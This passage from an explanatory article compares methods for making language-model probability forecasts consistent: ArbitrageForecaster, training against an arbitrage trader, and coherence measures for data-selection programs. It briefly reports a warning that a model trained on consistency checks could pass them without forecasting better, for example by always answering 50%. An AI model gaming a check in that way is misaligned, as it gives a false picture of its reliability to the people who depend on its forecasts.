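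Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. On questions from prediction markets, the arbitrageur's profit on the multiplication check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of this correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

### Correcting forecasts by trading them against each other

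The trades that earn the arbitrageur its profit also produce a consistent set of prices. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's answers without changing the model:

1. It takes a question and generates related ones, such as its negation.
2. It asks the model for a forecast on each.
3. It calculates the prices at which the arbitrageur would leave the market, and returns the price for the original question.

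The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 for a question, 0.60 for a paraphrase of it and 0.70 for a paraphrase of that. ArbitrageForecaster uses the second answer to correct the first to about 0.55, and the third to correct the second to about 0.65. Repeating the process brings such answers closer together if it converges.

The table shows the effect on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for questions based on news articles. The "evidence" correction brings in a new related event each time and uses the rule that a forecast should equal the weighted average of what it would be if that event did or didn't happen. The first six rows show the arbitrageur's average profit, and the last shows the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, which is 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%.

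| | Uncorrected | Negation correction, four rounds | Evidence correction, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Limits on the probability of "A and B" | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Probability of A × probability of B given A | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
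| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.173 |

The negation correction cut profit on negation by almost 90% but more than doubled it on the multiplication check. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50, B given A 0.60, and both together 0.30. These three forecasts are consistent, but the model also gives "not both" 0.50 instead of 0.70. The negation correction raises the forecast for both to about 0.40. If the forecasts for A and for B given A already agree with their negations, the correction leaves them unchanged. They still imply 0.30 for both, so the three forecasts are no longer consistent.

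The evidence correction lowered the average profit on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy. It may have helped more broadly because each round adds information about another event, but Paleka and colleagues don't consider the evidence clear. Overall, they found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the checks they hadn't used for correction. They tried few combinations because using all ten checks four levels deep would have cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

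They also warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to do so without forecasting better. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and evidence checks. As a remedy, they suggest an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail.

### What next-word training never compares

Dragonevskiy added a trader to the training. In his theorem about two authors who disagree, a model's rating of a claim depends on the style of the question, and ordinary training never compares the ratings that the two styles produce.

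One could object that the model is right to respond to style, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees that this is true of the training text. But a person's choice to ask a question in Russian instead of English is not evidence about whether the claim is true. A model that keeps responding to that choice will give different answers to the same question.

Dragonevskiy looked for such differences in three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. A trader who compared answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with answers to true-or-false questions in English made an average of 0.151 per unit staked against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.021 against the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.064 against the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but much less consistent when comparing the heights of mountains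 or the lengths of rivers. These results fit the theorem but don't confirm it, because a model that has learned a task badly can also answer inconsistently.

### Training against the trader

The trader in the training made two kinds of bets, for which the best trade is easy to calculate. One used a claim and its negation in the same format, and the other used the same claim in two formats. In its final form, the loss was

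loss = error on factual questions + λ × trader's profit + μ(p − t)²

Here p is the model's probability for a claim that the trader can bet on, and t is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. λ and μ are the weights on the second and third terms. The third term doesn't apply to claims about fictional people and things, for which 50% is a sensible answer.

The first version had no third term. The model learned from separate factual questions, but nothing rewarded it for being right about the claims the trader bet on. Negation violations almost disappeared, but two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on questions requiring a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that models collapsed either by giving every claim a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. A trader who bets only on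 contradictions makes no money in either case.

The third term penalizes both kinds of collapse. A model that always answers 50% has a squared error of 0.25 on every claim, and one that is certain of a falsehood has an error of 1. In the next experiment, eight of ten runs met the standard for stability. One of the other two had 84% accuracy on the chain questions, where the standard required 85%. Dragonevskiy also began keeping the best version from each run, chosen for both accuracy and consistency, so the third term may not account for all of the improvement.

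The table compares the 1.5-billion-parameter model before training with the same model after each of three kinds of training. All tests used claims that were not in the training data. Lower is better in the first three rows. The negation figures are medians, and the other measures of profit are means.

| | Before training | Factual questions only | Plus truth term | Plus truth term and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
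| Negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | not reported | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | not reported | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | not reported | 91% |

Training without the trader separates its effect from the truth term's. On negation, the truth term alone reduced the violation from 0.282 to 0.118, which makes sense because it taught the model that a claim and its negation have opposite answers. The trader produced the rest of the reduction. Across formats, the truth term alone didn't help, and profit fell to 0.041 only with the trader.

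### How far did the improvement spread?

*Transitivity* involves three claims, while the trader's bets during training involved only two. If a model assigns 90% probability to mountain A being higher than B, and 90% to B being higher than C, it should assign at least 80% to A being higher than C. If it assigns 50%, a trader can sell a ticket on each of the first two claims, buy one on the third, and make at least 0.30 whatever the heights are.

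Training on two-claim bets improved transitivity, a three-claim pattern, in all ten runs. Dragonevskiy had expected it to help only with new examples of the two-claim bets. The arbitrageur's profit was 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0015 when the bets were included. Most of that difference came from preventing the inconsistency that training on facts alone had added, since profit on the untrained model was only 0.0036.

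The transitivity test is also easy to pass, since a model that gives every claim 50%, or says yes to everything, gets a perfect score. The trained models' high accuracy on facts suggests that they hadn't collapsed in this way, but a low transitivity score alone is weak evidence that a model understands comparisons. In the earlier experiment, training didn't clearly improve consistency on claims joined by "and", which is also a three-claim pattern. The improvement in transitivity may therefore depend on shared words, since "higher than" also appeared in the training bets.

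Changing the wording is a more direct test. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family, on negations of the form "it is not the case that", then tested it on "it is false that". The violation was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. It was still hundreds of times higher than with the wording used in training, so only part of what the model had learned applied to negation in general. The Go programs similarly learned to stop some new variations of an attack but not others.

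All these tests used sentences built from templates. The calculation finds the best trade of each tested kind, so a cleverer trader couldn't win more from those kinds of trade on the same claims. There could still be profitable bets in ordinary text, where a trader would first have to work out which claims are related.

Dragonevskiy replaced the exact calculation with a small network that had to find the profitable bets itself. The network chose among four genuine pairs and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. Its inputs were the prices and simple features such as shared words, but not which pairs were genuine. The share of its budget placed on genuine pairs rose from about 50% to 75%. The model trained against it became about as consistent as one trained against the exact trader, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower and less stable,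 averaging 74%. The network still chose from a short list that the researcher had prepared, so it didn't have to invent a new kind of bet.

Results at 7 billion parameters were weaker. Negation violations fell from 0.118 to almost zero, but profit across formats fell only from 0.059 to 0.030. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. In a small follow-up, reducing the weight on the trader's profit or increasing the weight on truth avoided the collapse in all four new runs, so the settings may have caused the collapse rather than the size of the model.

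Part of the larger model's apparent consistency was overconfidence. Before any of this training, it gave most claims a probability close to 0% or 100%. A model that is certain a claim is true and its negation false passes the negation check even if it is wrong, which is a weakness of the measure.

### Why did the improvement spread in one study and not the other?

The clearest difference is that ArbitrageForecaster changed answers, while Dragonevskiy changed the model. Correcting one forecast leaves the model's other forecasts as they were, so the corrected forecast can easily conflict with them. Training changes weights that the model uses for many claims, and the loss covers thousands of examples, so a change that helps with one pair but hurts others is less likely to last.

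Another difference is that the truth term carries information about what is true, so it indicates which way the model should move when two of its answers conflict. The trader's profit doesn't show which answer is wrong, as in the laboratory money pumps, and ArbitrageForecaster compromises between the two.

One comparison in Dragonevskiy's results supports both explanations. He moved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the nearest coherent ones instead of training the model. This raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of rephrased claims. Forcing two answers to agree can pull a good answer toward a bad one. Correcting for negation similarly made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts less accurate.

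The tests also differed in difficulty. Paleka and colleagues included conditional probabilities and combinations of real future events, where even the uncorrected model did badly. In Dragonevskiy's study, the model was already nearly consistent on the pattern that improved. If Paleka and colleagues had used only the evidence correction, they would have reported improvement on every check, so the choice of bets matters as well as the method.

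No experiment has separated these explanations. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on the output of ArbitrageForecaster, which would change the weights without adding information about the truth. Testing that model on all ten checks would show how much of the difference comes from training alone.

### When does a contradiction change a decision?

A model can be useful for a particular purpose without being coherent about everything. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* defines coherence separately for each combination of a quantity the model predicts, the data it has seen so far, and the new data it is about to receive. The model is coherent for a given combination if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the new data arrive.

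Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance to rain on Sunday, and a 50% chance each to a cloudy and a clear Saturday. If it would raise its rain forecast to 60% after a cloudy Saturday and lower it to 30% after a clear one, its later forecast would average 45% instead of 50%, so this update is incoherent. Its update on a change in wind might still be coherent.

An inconsistency affects a decision only if it changes which option scores highest. Suppose a program scores one option at 5 and another at 4. If an inconsistency adds 2 to both scores, the program makes the same choice, but if it adds 2 only to the second, the choice changes. Even a small inconsistency can therefore matter when two options are close, though a large one may do no harm.

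*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* tested this on programs that choose which data to collect next. Two standard formulas score a batch of data by how much it should reduce a model's uncertainty. One starts from the uncertainty in the model's current prediction, and the other from that in the average of the model's expected later predictions. For a coherent model, the two scores are always the same. For eight approximate models, none of them a large language model, the formulas selected different data in 26% to 80% of decisions. The formula based on the current prediction led to worse results on average for every model.

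A model's degree of incoherence didn't predict the loss from choosing the worse formula when the formulas disagreed. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the formulas disagreed in 80% of decisions for one and 26% for the other, and the loss per disagreement was about nine times as large for the first. The loss depended mainly on how accurate the model was. But accuracy doesn't guarantee coherence. TabPFN, a network for making predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets but was often far less coherent than simpler methods.

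Making a model coherent about a sample of the cases that matter may be enough. In a simple regression problem, one approximate model chose worse data than random selection did. Making its predictions coherent for a small random share of the available data points closed most of the gap between it and an exactly coherent model.

Which of a language model's inconsistencies matter depends on what people do with its answers. Suppose a model gives a train a 90% chance of arriving on time when a traveller asks in English, and 70% when they ask in Russian. If the model traded at those odds, a trader could buy a bet that pays 1 for 0.70 and sell it back for 0.90, making 0.20 whether or not the train is on time. A traveller who books a connection whenever the chance is above 60% will book it either way. If they require 80%, whether they book depends on the language they ask in, although the trader's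 profit is the same in both cases.
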